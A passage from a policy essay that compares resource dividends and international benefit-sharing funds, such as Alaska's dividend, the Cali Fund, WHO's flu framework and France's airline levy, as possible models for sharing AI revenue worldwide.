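Mongolia's universal payments to about 2.8 million people cost around 700 billion tugrik a year, or roughly 5% of the country's economic output. Some of the money came from a $350 million advance that Chalco, a Chinese company, had paid for future coal deliveries. The state also began borrowing on international markets while the economy was growing by almost 14% a year. The payments stopped in 2012, the boom ended soon afterwards, and in 2017 the country needed a rescue led by the International Monetary Fund.

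*Resources to cash* (Yeung and Howes, 2015) describes the theory that if resource income goes straight to citizens and the state has to tax some of it back, officials have less to steal and people have more reason to watch how the state spends their taxes. Mongolia's record doesn't disprove this theory, because its government kept control of the income and handed out cash as one more item of spending. Yeung and Howes conclude that governments can overspend more easily on cash payments than on infrastructure, because cash is easier to give away than infrastructure is to build. An AI dividend based on forecasts of trillion-dollar profits would carry the same danger, especially if candidates competed to promise it.

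Bolivia has paid smaller sums to fewer people, but for longer. Since 2008 it has given a monthly pension, the Renta Dignidad, to residents aged 60 and over, whether or not they paid into a pension scheme. Most of the money comes from a 30% share of the country's direct tax on oil and gas production. The pension started at 200 bolivianos, about $28, and had reached 350 by 2019. People who receive another pension get somewhat less.

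About one in ten Bolivians qualifies for the pension, so each recipient gets roughly ten times what they would if the same money were shared among everyone. A Bolivian government research unit compared households with members just above and just below the minimum age and estimated that the pension reduced poverty among recipient households by roughly 14 percentage points. A minimum age also gives most people a reason to support the scheme, since they expect to reach it.

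Bolivia's scheme is vulnerable because it depends largely on current income. Gas production has roughly halved since its peak in 2014, and consumer prices rose by about 20% in 2025, so the government has to find more money from a shrinking source to maintain the pension's real value. Alaska's oil output has fallen even further from its peak in the 1980s, but the state has invested part of its royalties since 1977.

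### The Eastern Cherokee casino payments

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina with about 16,000 members, opened a large casino on its land in 1997. Half of the profits go to the tribal government and half to the members in equal shares. Yelizarova puts the payments at $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year. A trust holds children's shares until they become adults, and they often have to complete a money management course before they receive the money.

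The Great Smoky Mountains Study, led by the epidemiologist Jane Costello, had been following 1,420 children in the area since 1993, about a quarter of them Native American, when the payments began. Behavioural problems then declined among Cherokee children whose families had risen out of poverty, to about the rate among children who had never been poor. Anxiety and depression hardly changed.

In 2010 the economist Randall Akee, Costello and others studied how the children fared as they grew up, comparing Cherokee children who were young when the payments began with older ones, who had less time at home with the extra money. They used non-Native children in the same counties to allow for changes that affected everyone. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year was associated with about one more year of education by the age of 21 and a 22% lower chance of having committed a minor crime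 at 16 or 17. Parents did not work less. These effects are large, but they come from a few hundred Native children in one place, and the casino brought jobs as well as payments.

The money also had some bad effects. Tim Bruckner and colleagues found more accidental deaths among the Cherokee in months when the tribe made large payments. Devitt reports that an 11-year New York University study found no increase in serious injuries or deaths linked to Alaska's dividend. Both results may be right, because each Cherokee payment was usually several times larger than a recent Alaskan dividend. If so, smaller and more frequent payments would be safer, although they cost more to deliver.

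### Whether AI can serve as an oilfield

Oil companies can't move Alaska's oil fields, and once a company has drilled its wells, it will usually accept a high tax rather than abandon them. Governments have less bargaining power before drilling starts. In 2006 Mongolia imposed a 68% tax on profits from high copper and gold prices. The foreign investors planning the giant Oyu Tolgoi copper mine were unwilling to build it on those terms, and in 2009 parliament agreed to repeal the tax.

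AI companies have this bargaining power far more often. A data centre is hard to move, but its chips go out of date within several years, and the company can put the next ones in another country. The model itself is a file that a company can copy abroad in hours. AI users are much less mobile, so for most countries the nearest equivalent to an oilfield is the local market. A government can tax what residents spend on AI wherever the developer is based, but this raises the least where people are poorest.

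Alaska also owned the land under its largest oilfield and charged companies royalties as a landlord would, whereas no government owns the open web. The Cherokee casino may be the better comparison, because much of its profit comes from laws that limit who may run a casino in the region. That advantage is shrinking as other casinos open nearby. The broad copyright exemptions that AI companies want would be a similar legal privilege, and a government could charge for them even though it owns none of the text.

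Any income from AI may be shorter-lived than income from oil, since competitors can match a leading model within months. Alaska and Norway invested their oil income in shares, bonds and property all over the world, so their funds no longer depend on how much oil they can pump. An AI fund that held only AI shares would be as exposed to one industry as an oil fund that invested only in oil companies.

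### Who is on the list and who defends it

The six schemes determine eligibility by residence, citizenship, age or tribal membership, and none measures what each recipient contributed. Governments already had the records needed to check eligibility or could collect them. Iran could sign up its population within months because people had national identity numbers and most could open bank accounts. Alaska checks applications every year. The Cherokee tribe keeps a membership roll that goes back to a list drawn up in the 1920s.

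Nobody has a list of the people whose writing trained AI models, so a worldwide dividend would need another way to decide who is eligible. The world has about 200 national registers, of very uneven quality. Members on the Cherokee roll still receive their payments even if they move to California or Canada, because one body keeps the list and the right to payment comes with membership. A world fund could work the same way, but it would need to keep a list of billions of people, many of whom have no identity documents.

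The number of recipients also affects the size of the payments. Alaska's limit of $4.0 billion comes to $5,400 for each resident, but would be 48 cents for each person on Earth. The shares Anthropic has pledged are worth nearly as much as Alaska's whole fund, but they too would be divided among billions of people. Even Norway's $60 billion a year would come to about $7 each.

Voters defended the Alaskan dividend for a long time. In 1999 the state asked them whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget. According to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Permanent Fund to Balance State Budget Advisory Question (1999)*, the plan guaranteed dividends of at least $1,700 a person that year and the next, and about $1,340 after that. Must Read Alaska's *Way-back machine* reports that 83% still voted no. The vote was advisory, but legislators kept the dividend formula until the oil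 price collapsed. Governor Bill Walker dropped his re-election campaign in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising full dividends.

Alaska's governor, Mike Dunleavy, has been unable to get the legislature to pay the larger dividends he promised. Public pressure has kept some dividend going every year since 1982, but it hasn't protected the amount. In Mongolia, voters' enthusiasm made matters worse because the parties competed to promise more. Voters are better at defending a payment they already receive than the savings behind it, so a durable fund needs a firm limit on withdrawals and a rule against spending its capital, as well as popular support.

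If Washington set up an AI fund and sent a tenth of its payments overseas, a future Congress could cancel that tenth without losing votes abroad, because the recipients there would have none, and each American would gain. Alaska's legislators cut a payment that goes to most of their own voters by about two-thirds, so foreigners could hardly expect better treatment in a budget crisis. Yelizarova notes that Alaskans don't own their share of the fund, while Cherokee members have a legal entitlement under tribal law. Contributors in other countries would need something stronger than a legal entitlement, because the government paying them could change the law. They might get it from a treaty, if their own governments could retaliate when the money stopped, or from a trust in another country that already held the shares.

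## Funds paid for by users of a shared resource

Several international agreements already try to collect money from companies on behalf of other countries. They are based on benefit-sharing, the principle in international law that those who profit from a shared resource should give part of the profit to its providers. These resources include genetic data, seeds, flu viruses and metals on the ocean floor.

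### The Cali Fund

Genetic data is the closest match to AI training data. Biologists who read the genes of a plant, animal or microbe usually put the result in a public database, where anyone can copy it for free. Diplomats call these records digital sequence information.

Nearly every country except the United States belongs to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a 1992 treaty under which countries control their own biological resources. A 2010 agreement under the CBD, the Nagoya Protocol, lets a country demand a share of the profit before it allows a company to take samples. This works for physical samples, such as leaves or mud, but not for genetic sequences in a public database. A company in Boston could download the sequence of a useful gene from a microbe in a Kenyan lake and have a laboratory make the DNA without ever contacting Kenya. Similarly, an AI developer can scrape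 a Kenyan blogger's posts without contacting the blogger or agreeing to share the profit.

Governments meeting in Cali, Colombia, responded on November 1, 2024. Their decision, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), created a fund that companies profiting from the data should pay into. The fund opened in February 2025. According to the Cali Fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report*, a company should contribute if it exceeds two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The suggested rate is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. Half the money is for Indigenous peoples and local communities, and the rest is for developing countries.

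The decision names seven sectors, including drugs, cosmetics, plant breeding and information services related to genetic data, and it puts AI in the last of these. The rates apply to a company's total profit or revenue, even if little of it depends on genetic data. Google's parent, Alphabet, owns AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes and learned partly from public sequence databases. Alphabet's 2025 revenue was about $400 billion, so 0.1% of it would be about $400 million.

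Payment is voluntary, and the decision only invites governments to encourage companies to contribute. By October 20, 2026, the fund had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The first gift was $1,000 from TierraViva AI, a British company, followed by $5,000 from Prozomix, also British, and $1,085 from the Belgian company E-BIOM. Two others had pledged $3,571. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature Fund* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that the UN had hoped for $1 billion to $10 billion a year. A single company exactly at the thresholds for sales and profit would be expected to pay $50,000 a year, about seven times the fund's total receipts.

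Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI explains that a company may see no reason to pay while its competitors don't. Windfall clauses have the same problem. Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet says that no country has passed, or is discussing, a law to encourage contributions.

The drug industry's international federation also objects to the terms. In a submission to the UN, it called the rates "commercially unrealistic" and asked that companies choose their own amounts. It also wanted a guarantee that paying into the fund would replace anything a company owed for the same data under national law. The guarantee is a reasonable request because a company could otherwise be charged twice. Makowska-Curran (2026), in *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, a working paper from the London School of Economics, notes that Brazil, India and Malaysia have extended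 their own laws to sequence data from their territory. The request to let companies choose their own amounts is harder to justify, since they can already do so and nearly all of them have chosen to pay nothing.

### What governments agreed in Yerevan

Third World Network noted that governments were due to confirm or change the thresholds and rates at the CBD's next conference, which took place in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries signed off on all the major texts. The text on the Cali Fund that the conference president submitted, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, reaffirms that the rates are indicative, so companies still don't have to pay them.

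The text leaves the harder questions to a working group, which is to report to the next conference in Quito, Ecuador, in 2028 if its meetings are funded. The group will consider what counts as "direct and indirect use" of genetic data, and whether companies could pay based on particular products and services instead of their whole business. Both questions would come up immediately in a fund for AI training data. For example, a supermarket that uses a chatbot to answer complaints also benefits from the training data, and somebody would have to decide whether it owes anything.

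Companies that pay will get a yearly certificate meant to protect them from a second charge. The text still includes a question for countries about what they would need to do before their own laws recognised the certificate, so for now it may only prove payment.

Until the 2028 conference, which is due to adopt a permanent formula for dividing the money, the fund can make payments only if it has raised $150 million. At the pace of its first 20 months, that would take about 35,000 years. If it does reach that sum in time, an interim formula would divide the money as follows:

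- $75 million for developing countries, of which 20% goes in equal shares, 10% by national income per person (poorer countries get more) and 70% by an index of biodiversity;
- $67.5 million for Indigenous peoples and local communities in developing countries, divided among the countries in the same way;
- $7.5 million for Indigenous peoples and local communities in developed countries.

The interim formula does not account for where the genetic data came from, although the 2024 decision listed origin as one of three criteria.

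The fund also had no money to set up its own secretariat in 2025, so CBD employees ran it part-time. CBD's official closing release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), reports nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding but leaves out the Cali Fund.

### Dividing money by where the data came from

Makowska-Curran's paper, published four months before the Yerevan conference, estimates what the fund could raise and who would receive it. It identifies 21,690 companies in 100 countries that are large enough and work in the right sectors. Because the decision lets companies pay on either profit or revenue, the paper assumes that each picks the cheaper option. A company with revenue $R$ and after-tax profit $\pi$ then pays

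$$C = \min\bigl(0.001R,\; 0.01\max(0,\pi)\bigr).$$

A company with a profit margin above 10% pays less on revenue than on profit. The AI company imagined earlier, with $100 billion in sales and $30 billion in profit, would pay $100 million, or 1.2 cents for each person on Earth. If it had the same sales but made a loss, it would pay nothing. Charging every company on revenue alone, or on profit alone, would roughly double the total.

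If every eligible company paid, the fund would raise about $3.6 billion a year, or 44 cents per person worldwide. The paper's central estimate for a voluntary fund, based on how many companies have joined other voluntary schemes, is $929 million, or 11 cents. Information and AI companies would supply a quarter of the money if everyone paid, but only 11% of a voluntary fund, which the paper assumes few of them would pay into. The estimates exclude American companies because the United States has not joined the CBD.

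The $929 million figure now looks far too optimistic. Even the paper's slow-start scenario has the fund collecting a tenth of that, about $93 million, in 2026. But the paper's method for dividing the money doesn't depend on the total.

The 2024 decision says that the division should reflect biodiversity, the geographic origin of the data and countries' needs. It doesn't say how to measure these or combine them. Makowska-Curran measures biodiversity with an index of how much of a country's wildlife its remaining habitat can support. Need is the inverse of the country's assessed contribution to the UN budget, which is lowest for poor countries. For origin, the paper counts the records in the main public sequence databases that name the country where somebody collected the organism. It then gives each criterion a weight $w$ and adds the results, so that country $i$ receives a share

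$$s_i = \frac{w_B B_i + w_G G_i + w_N N_i}{\sum_j \left(w_B B_j + w_G G_j + w_N N_j\right)},$$

where $B$, $G$ and $N$ are its scores for biodiversity, geographic origin and need. The alternative is to multiply the three scores, each raised to the power of its weight. One of the Global Environment Facility's funding formulas works this way, and a country that scores close to zero on anything then gets little.

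The table shows the shares for Western countries and African states under different rules. The Western group is mainly western Europe, Canada and Australia.

| Rule | Western countries | African states |
|---|---|---|
| Data origin only | 47.8% | 6.4% |
| Need only | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Equal weights, scores from 0 to 1, added | 9.5% | 31.6% |
| Equal weights, scores from 0 to 1, multiplied | 7.6% | 35.5% |
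| Equal weights, scores as shares of the world total, added | 21.3% | 25.1% |
| Equal weights, scores as shares of the world total, multiplied | 8.0% | 35.3% |

Dividing the money by where the data came from sends nearly half of it to rich countries with strong research systems, because their laboratories collect, sequence and label far more organisms. Only 15% of sequences are labelled with a country, and Canada accounts for 29% of those. The split therefore depends more on which countries kept good records than on whose wildlife was useful.

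The last four rows all weight the three criteria equally, yet the Western share ranges from 7.6% to 21.3%. The largest shift, 13.3 percentage points, comes from multiplying instead of adding when the scores are shares of the world total. For example, if there were only two countries, and the first had 90% of the recorded data, half the biodiversity and 1% of the need, adding with equal weights would give it 47% of the money. Multiplying would give it 31%, because its very low score for need would reduce the whole product.

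The choice of scale affects how the money is divided as much as the formula does. On a scale from 0 to 1, Canada scores 1 for data origin and nearly every other country scores close to 0, so the origin scores of all 191 countries add up to very little. Biodiversity scores are spread fairly evenly. The paper's summary statistics imply that, with nominally equal weights on this scale, origin determines less than 3% of the money and biodiversity about 65%. Canada has 440 times as many records as the median country, but the logarithm of its count is only 1.7 times as large. Using logarithms instead of raw counts reduces Western countries' share from 47.8% to 16.0% when the money is divided by origin alone.

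Governments can calculate how different weights would affect them. Thirty-three countries would gain money overall under some weights and lose money under others. Canada would gain about $2 million a year under equal weights and $131 million if only origin counted, though the paper's figures for Canadian companies are incomplete by its own account.

An AI fund that divided its money by data origin would probably have worse results. Genetic records have a field for the country, though most people leave it blank, and forum posts have none. Any substitute for origin, such as language, server location or page count, would favour countries that had fast internet and many writers early on. A $1 billion fund split in the proportions above would give people in the Western group roughly 80 cents each and Africans about 4 cents. A defender of payment for work could coherently argue that this is fair,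 because the Western group supplied more of the text. But the genetic evidence suggests that the count would be wrong, and that officials choosing a scale or a logarithm would move more money than any plausible correction to the count.

The interim formula from Yerevan avoids the problem by leaving out origin. An AI fund could do the same, but its payments would then be a return on common knowledge rather than compensation for anyone's particular data.

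### Seeds, viruses and the seabed

Plant breeders have had a sharing scheme since 2004, when the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture came into force. It covers 64 food and fodder crops, and public gene banks supply samples of them to breeders under a standard contract. If a breeder sells a new variety made from a sample and stops others from using it for further breeding, usually with a patent, the contract requires the breeder to pay 0.77% of the sales to the treaty's Benefit-sharing Fund, or $77,000 on sales of $10 million. Payment is voluntary if the breeder lets others use the variety for further breeding.

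Gene banks have sent out millions of samples, but the first compulsory payment, about $119,000 from the vegetable breeder Nunhems, did not come until 2018. Governments, including Norway's, have supplied most of the fund's money. Developing a variety can take ten years or more, and many European breeders owe nothing because they use a form of protection that lets rivals breed from their plants. Large companies also have their own seed collections. Negotiators began working on a better system in 2013, but a 2019 meeting in Rome ended without agreement.

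The World Health Organization (WHO) has done better with flu. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending it samples of H5N1 bird flu, after an Australian company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, national laboratories send flu viruses to a network that WHO coordinates, and vaccine makers that want the viruses sign a contract. These companies typically promise to set aside about a tenth of the vaccine they make in a pandemic, to donate or sell at a low price.

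Companies that use the network also owe $28 million a year between them, half of what it cost to run when the framework began. WHO has collected more than $200 million from them since 2012, and much of the money pays for laboratories and disease monitoring in poorer countries. The annual sum is only a third of a cent per person worldwide, although in a severe pandemic the vaccine could be worth far more than the cash.

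Governments want a similar arrangement for other dangerous germs. WHO records that its members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025. But they left the terms for sharing germs and their genetic sequences to an annex, and countries can't sign the agreement until they have settled the annex. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year to do so.

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two designs under negotiation, one from the African countries and one from the European Union. Both include a network of laboratories, recognised sequence databases and binding contracts with companies. They differ over who holds the samples and data, on what conditions others may use them, and when a company's duty to share begins. In December 2025 more than 80 countries submitted draft standard contracts, so that companies would know the terms in advance and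 couldn't bargain them down in an emergency. Others would rather put minimum terms in the annex and leave WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer.

Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that talks in September brought positions closer but ended without agreement. Delegates had not yet settled even whether the annex would cover flu. After another round in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target.

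Of these resources, the seabed has the strongest legal basis for sharing. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed that the ocean floor beyond national waters belong to everyone. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the minerals there the "common heritage of mankind" and requires countries to share the financial benefits fairly. To mine them, a company needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority and the backing of a member country. The Authority has issued about 30 exploration contracts, each with a $500,000 application fee and yearly charges. It has received no royalties, because nobody has yet mined commercially under its rules.

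The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining the international seabed, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for one through its American subsidiary. The Authority objected that no country can license mining there on its own. If the company goes ahead, it will test whether the common heritage principle can be enforced against those who ignore it.

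| Scheme | Who has to pay | What payers get | Money from companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cali Fund | Nobody, though large users of genetic data should | A certificate of uncertain legal effect | $7,085 by October 2026 |
| Plant treaty fund | Breeders who restrict a variety made from pooled seed | Seed samples | First compulsory payment of about $119,000 in 2018 |
| WHO flu framework | Companies that use the laboratory network | Virus samples and a place in the network | About $28 million a year |
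| International Seabed Authority | Holders of its contracts | The sole right to explore a site | Fees, but no royalties |

### Why some users pay

One explanation for this record is that companies pay when somebody can refuse them access. It fits the two clearest cases. WHO's network holds the viruses and doesn't give them to a vaccine maker that won't sign its agreement. The Cali Fund has raised very little money, and nobody can refuse a company a sequence that it downloaded years ago.

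The seed treaty fits this pattern only partly. A gene bank could refuse a sample, but the treaty's members promised easy access and put off payment until a product came to market. By then the breeder has had the seed for a decade and needs nothing more from the gene bank. Being able to withhold a resource therefore seems to help only if payment is due while the company still needs the resource. Vaccine makers keep needing new samples because flu viruses change every year. Sequence data weakens the seed contract further, because the obligation to pay comes with the physical sample, and a breeder who works from a published sequence doesn't sign the contract.

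The seabed is a difficult case because the International Seabed Authority has some control over mining but no mines to collect royalties from. It can withhold legal permission, which matters to a company that has to borrow billions of dollars, but its control is weaker if a powerful country issues its own permits.

There are other possible explanations. The Cali Fund is less than two years old, and its payments are voluntary, whereas the flu payments are a condition of taking part. But governments made the Cali payments voluntary partly because they had nothing to withhold, so the effect of voluntary payment is hard to separate from the effect of having nothing to withhold. Governments also collect taxes from companies that don't depend on them for anything in particular, so the explanation based on withholding is most useful for international bodies, which have no power to tax. Four cases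 can't establish a rule, but they make it doubtful that a fund for AI data would raise much just by announcing a rate.

### Data that developers already have

Writers can no longer withdraw most of the text used to train today's models, and the exceptions are few. A writer can delete an old blog, but copies remain in Common Crawl's public archive and on developers' machines. The models are also hard to recall, especially those whose weights anyone can download.

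A court or regulator can still make a company give up data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition software it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated book files as part of the *Bartz* settlement. The threat of losing a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train would make almost any developer negotiate. But someone must first show that the company obtained particular data illegally, which is difficult for ordinary web pages, and a Kenyan regulator can't order a company in San Francisco to delete anything.

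AI developers need a continuing supply of new data, much as vaccine makers need new samples of flu viruses. The training data of a model trained last year doesn't cover this year's news, laws or software. Publishers and others who still produce scarce material therefore have some leverage, as they would in collective bargaining. But much of the newest material comes from chatbot users, who supply it whenever they type, and few of them are likely to stop in order to help a worldwide fund.

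Companies sometimes pay for convenient access to free material. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sells Google and others a fast, reliable and well-organised feed of articles that anyone may copy. The price mostly reflects the value of this service rather than the value of the knowledge. An AI fund could sell something similar, such as clean, properly documented datasets in languages for which developers struggle to find data. The fund might cover its costs this way, but would be unlikely to pay a dividend.

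The pandemic talks suggest another approach: placing new data in recognised databases that companies can use only under contract. An international archive of speech and text could work this way, with separate terms for commercial AI training. But open sequence databases are as useful to a laboratory in Nairobi as to a drug company in Basel, and checks strict enough to stop a determined AI developer would also slow down students and small companies. A free exception for research would help, although developers could then train models through a university partner. A contract also binds only those who sign it, so one leaked copy could undo the arrangement.

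Developers that already have the training text still need electricity, permission to sell in each country, and in some places a legal exemption for the copying they have already done. A group of governments could make any of these conditional on payments to a common fund, as WHO does with access to viruses. Countries with many paying customers would have the most to withhold. Countries whose people wrote a lot of the text but buy few AI services would depend on the others to share the money.

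## Money moved between countries by governments

Most of the money that governments send to other countries is foreign aid, which parliaments in donor countries can cut in any budget. A few schemes are harder to cut because they rely on a special tax, a fixed formula or shared law.

### A tax on plane tickets

In July 2006 France began adding a small charge to flights from its airports to pay for medicines in poorer countries. The charge ranged from €1 for an economy seat within Europe to €40 for a long-haul business seat. Each country that takes part in the scheme taxes flights under its own law and agrees to support Unitaid, a body hosted by WHO that works to make treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria better and cheaper. According to Brookings (2016), this is not strictly a global tax, because no world authority levies it or divides the proceeds.

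By the middle of 2006, 19 countries had taken first steps towards an airline ticket levy, according to UNAIDS. Leading Group's *Airline ticket levy information sheet* (2023) lists only eight that followed France: Cameroon, Chile, the Republic of the Congo, Madagascar, Mali, Mauritius, Niger and South Korea. Norway gives Unitaid part of a carbon tax instead. Brazil works out what a ticket levy would have raised and pays that amount from its budget.

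France's levy on airline tickets raised €162 million to €175 million a year at first, according to Leading Group's *Fiche d’information relative à la taxe sur les billets d’avion* (2023). That was roughly €2.60 per resident. By August 2012 it had supplied €716 million to Unitaid, €125 million to repay a loan for vaccines and €60 million to the Global Fund, which, like Unitaid, fights HIV, tuberculosis and malaria.

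The other levies raised very little. Unitaid's *Audited financial statements* (2025) show that it received $4.3 billion between 2006 and 2024, of which France gave 56%. The United Kingdom gave another 21% from its ordinary budget. Ten small donors, including six of the African countries with a levy, gave $23 million in total. Unitaid's average income of $226 million a year is less than 3 cents for each person in the world. Shared out as cash, it would have made almost no difference to anyone, but Unitaid could use it to buy medicines in bulk and push down their prices.

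The levy lasted partly because it was too small to change many people's travel plans. A French parliamentary report in 2011 found that it had not harmed air traffic or airline jobs, according to Unitaid. GSDRC's *Micro levies for global public goods* reports that such charges give steadier income than aid budgets, though they do not raise large sums. The levy also needed no treaty, and four French presidents in a row supported it.

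France still collects its tax on airline tickets but no longer reserves any of it for global health. The 2025 budget abolished the solidarity fund that had passed the money on. In March 2025 France raised the rates for scheduled flights to between €7.40 and €120. According to an amendment filed in the Assemblée nationale, the expected yield was €850 million a year, and the increase caused ticket sales to Paris to fall.

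Gouffier Valente, Berville and colleagues (2025), in *Amendement n° I-1539 (Rect)*, proposed reserving €738 million a year for the French Development Agency. Of this, €528 million matched what a tax on share trading used to supply, which leaves €210 million for the tax on plane tickets. The amendment lapsed. Aid now competes with other spending in the ordinary budget, and allAfrica's *France Cuts Funding for Global Fund to Fight Aids, TB and Malaria* reports that the 2026 budget would leave French aid 38% below its 2024 level.

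The earmark had lasted about 18 years, longer than most aid programmes. But it was a clause in French law, and the patients who benefited from it could not vote in France or sue when it ended. France's three-year agreement to give Unitaid €85 million a year also ran only to the end of 2025.

### A charge on ships' emissions

The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, designed a charge that ship owners would pay directly into an international Net-Zero Fund instead of to national treasuries. Governments approved the plan in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16 (Gabbatiss, 2025, *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*).

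The plan covers ships over 5,000 gross tonnage and sets two limits on the greenhouse gases a ship may emit for each unit of energy it uses. In 2028 the easier limit would be 4% below a reference level and the harder one 17% below. Owners would pay $100 for each tonne emitted between the two limits and $380 for each tonne above the easier one.

A ship that emits 10,000 tonnes a year, exactly the reference level for the energy it uses, is allowed 9,600 tonnes under the easier limit and 8,300 under the harder one. The owner pays $130,000 for the 1,300 tonnes between the limits and $152,000 for the 400 tonnes above the easier one, a total of $282,000. Pacific island states had wanted a flat charge of at least $150 on every tonne, which would have cost the same ship at least $1.5 million.

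Researchers at University College London expected the charge to raise $11 billion to $12 billion a year at first, about $1.40 for each person on Earth. None of it would have gone to individuals. The fund was meant to reward ships that used cleaner fuel and to help developing countries adapt. The researchers thought the rewards alone might cost $12 billion to $24 billion a year by the early 2030s.

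The charge would have been hard to avoid because, as the IMO explains, the rules apply whatever flag a ship flies, and governments can inspect foreign ships in their ports. But adopting the rules takes a two-thirds majority of those voting among the pollution treaty's 108 parties, and this requirement gave opponents time to pressure other governments.

The formal vote was due in October 2025. A week earlier, the United States threatened to punish any country that supported the plan (AFP, *US threatens to sanction nations that back shipping carbon tax*, 2025). The measures it was considering included visa restrictions (Mcarthur, *US Rejects UN’s Global Carbon Tax Proposal*, 2025). Singapore moved to delay the decision, Saudi Arabia asked for a vote, and delegates agreed by 57 to 49 to wait a year (Lamart, Nicholls and Campbell). The plan had won about 80% of the votes cast six months earlier,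 so the American threats probably changed the result.

The IMO met again in the first week of December 2026 and did not vote on the plan. Its secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said member states wanted a compromise and forcing a decision would make later work harder (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Governments instead approved the outline of a weaker text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Ships would not have to comply before 2030.

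The outline would also let companies invest in projects that cut shipping emissions instead of paying into the fund. In Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), a delegate close to the talks warns that if ship owners choose the projects and keep the returns, the money will go to profitable places and small island states will come last. AI companies could ask for the same concession. As its contribution to a world fund, a developer might offer to build a data centre in Kenya that it would own and profit from.

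### New reserves for every government

In August 2021 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) issued $650 billion in special drawing rights, a reserve asset that a government can exchange with another government for dollars, euros or other major currencies. A government pays interest on the rights it uses. The IMF divided the rights by quota, each country's financial stake in the institution, which depends mainly on the size of the country's economy.

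The United States received about $113 billion, or $340 per American. The 69 countries that the IMF then treated as low-income received about $21 billion in total, or roughly $14 for each of their 1.5 billion people. An equal split would have given every country $82 per person.

The IMF could act within months because no taxpayer had to pay, and the amount was just small enough for the US government to approve without a vote in Congress. Passing some of the money on to poorer countries took much longer. The G20 set a goal of $100 billion, and pledges reached that figure in 2023. The richer countries mostly lent their share to IMF trusts, which lend it on, because central banks wanted to keep counting the money as reserves and European Union law restricts them from financing governments. The US government needed permission from Congress to lend any of its share.

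A fund that divided AI money by economic size would have the same bias. Out of $1 billion, the quota formula would give each American about 51 cents and each person in the low-income group about 2 cents. The episode also suggests that agreeing on a fair formula before the money arrives is much easier than asking governments to return it.

### Transfers within the European Union

The European Union has set aside about €392 billion for regional development from 2021 to 2027, roughly a third of its budget. That averages €125 a year for each resident, but most of the money goes to regions where output per head is below 75% of the EU average, and people there get far more. Poland's share is about €76 billion, or €290 per Pole each year. Governments spend the money on projects such as railways, research and job training, and usually have to add some of their own.

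The EU's main regional fund dates from 1975. It has lasted partly because member states settle the budget for seven years at a time, and most of each country's contribution follows a formula tied to national income. A government that refuses to pay breaks EU law and can be taken to the EU's court. Contributing countries also benefit, because their companies can sell freely in the regions the money develops. To stop contributing, a country has to leave the EU and lose that access, as the United Kingdom did.

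The EU can also withhold money from recipients. Since 2022 it has frozen billions of euros intended for Hungary over concerns about corruption and the independence of the courts. It can do this because Hungary accepted the rules when it joined.

The regional funds are the best evidence that governments will keep paying for people in other countries, but the whole EU budget is only about 1% of its members' income, even though they share a parliament, court and market. A group of countries sharing AI revenue would start without any of the three. It could still copy the seven-year commitments and link payments with access to one another's markets for AI services.

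### Falling aid budgets

In 2024 the main donor countries gave about $212 billion in aid, a third of 1% of their combined national income and more than $10 billion less than the year before. The cuts have since deepened. The United States, the largest donor, dismantled its aid agency in 2025. The Global Fund's *Progress Against the World’s Deadliest Infectious Diseases Is on a Knife-Edge* (2026) describes that year's cuts to international health funding as unprecedented in scale and speed.

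The Global Fund sought $18 billion for its work in the following years but raised $11.34 billion at its pledging event, according to Devex's *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge*. The United States still pledged $4.6 billion, which was a surprise. Germany plans further cuts to global health funding in its 2027 budget while it spends more on defence (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding*), though some German legislators are resisting.

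This is a poor time to ask governments for a new voluntary transfer. AI money could also replace aid instead of adding to it. If a country sent $500 million from an AI levy abroad and cut its aid budget by the same amount, people in poorer countries would gain nothing.

### The Global Justice Fund

*The Global Justice Report* (2026), from the Global Justice Project at the World Inequality Lab in Paris, proposes a Global Justice Fund that would spend an average of 10.3% of world output each year from 2026 to 2060. Foreign aid and the budgets of the UN, the IMF and the World Bank together come to less than 0.4% of world output.

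The money would come from two worldwide taxes on about 1% of the population, in addition to national taxes. A wealth tax would start at ten times the world's average wealth and rise to 20% a year on billionaires. An income tax would rise to 90% at the top.

At first, most of the revenue would go into a World Sovereign Fund, which would grow to about 60% of the world's yearly output by 2035. At today's output that is about $70 trillion, more than the $61 trillion a fund would need to pay everyone on Earth a dollar a day. Returns on the World Sovereign Fund would supply about three-quarters of the Global Justice Fund's income by 2050 and all of it by 2100.

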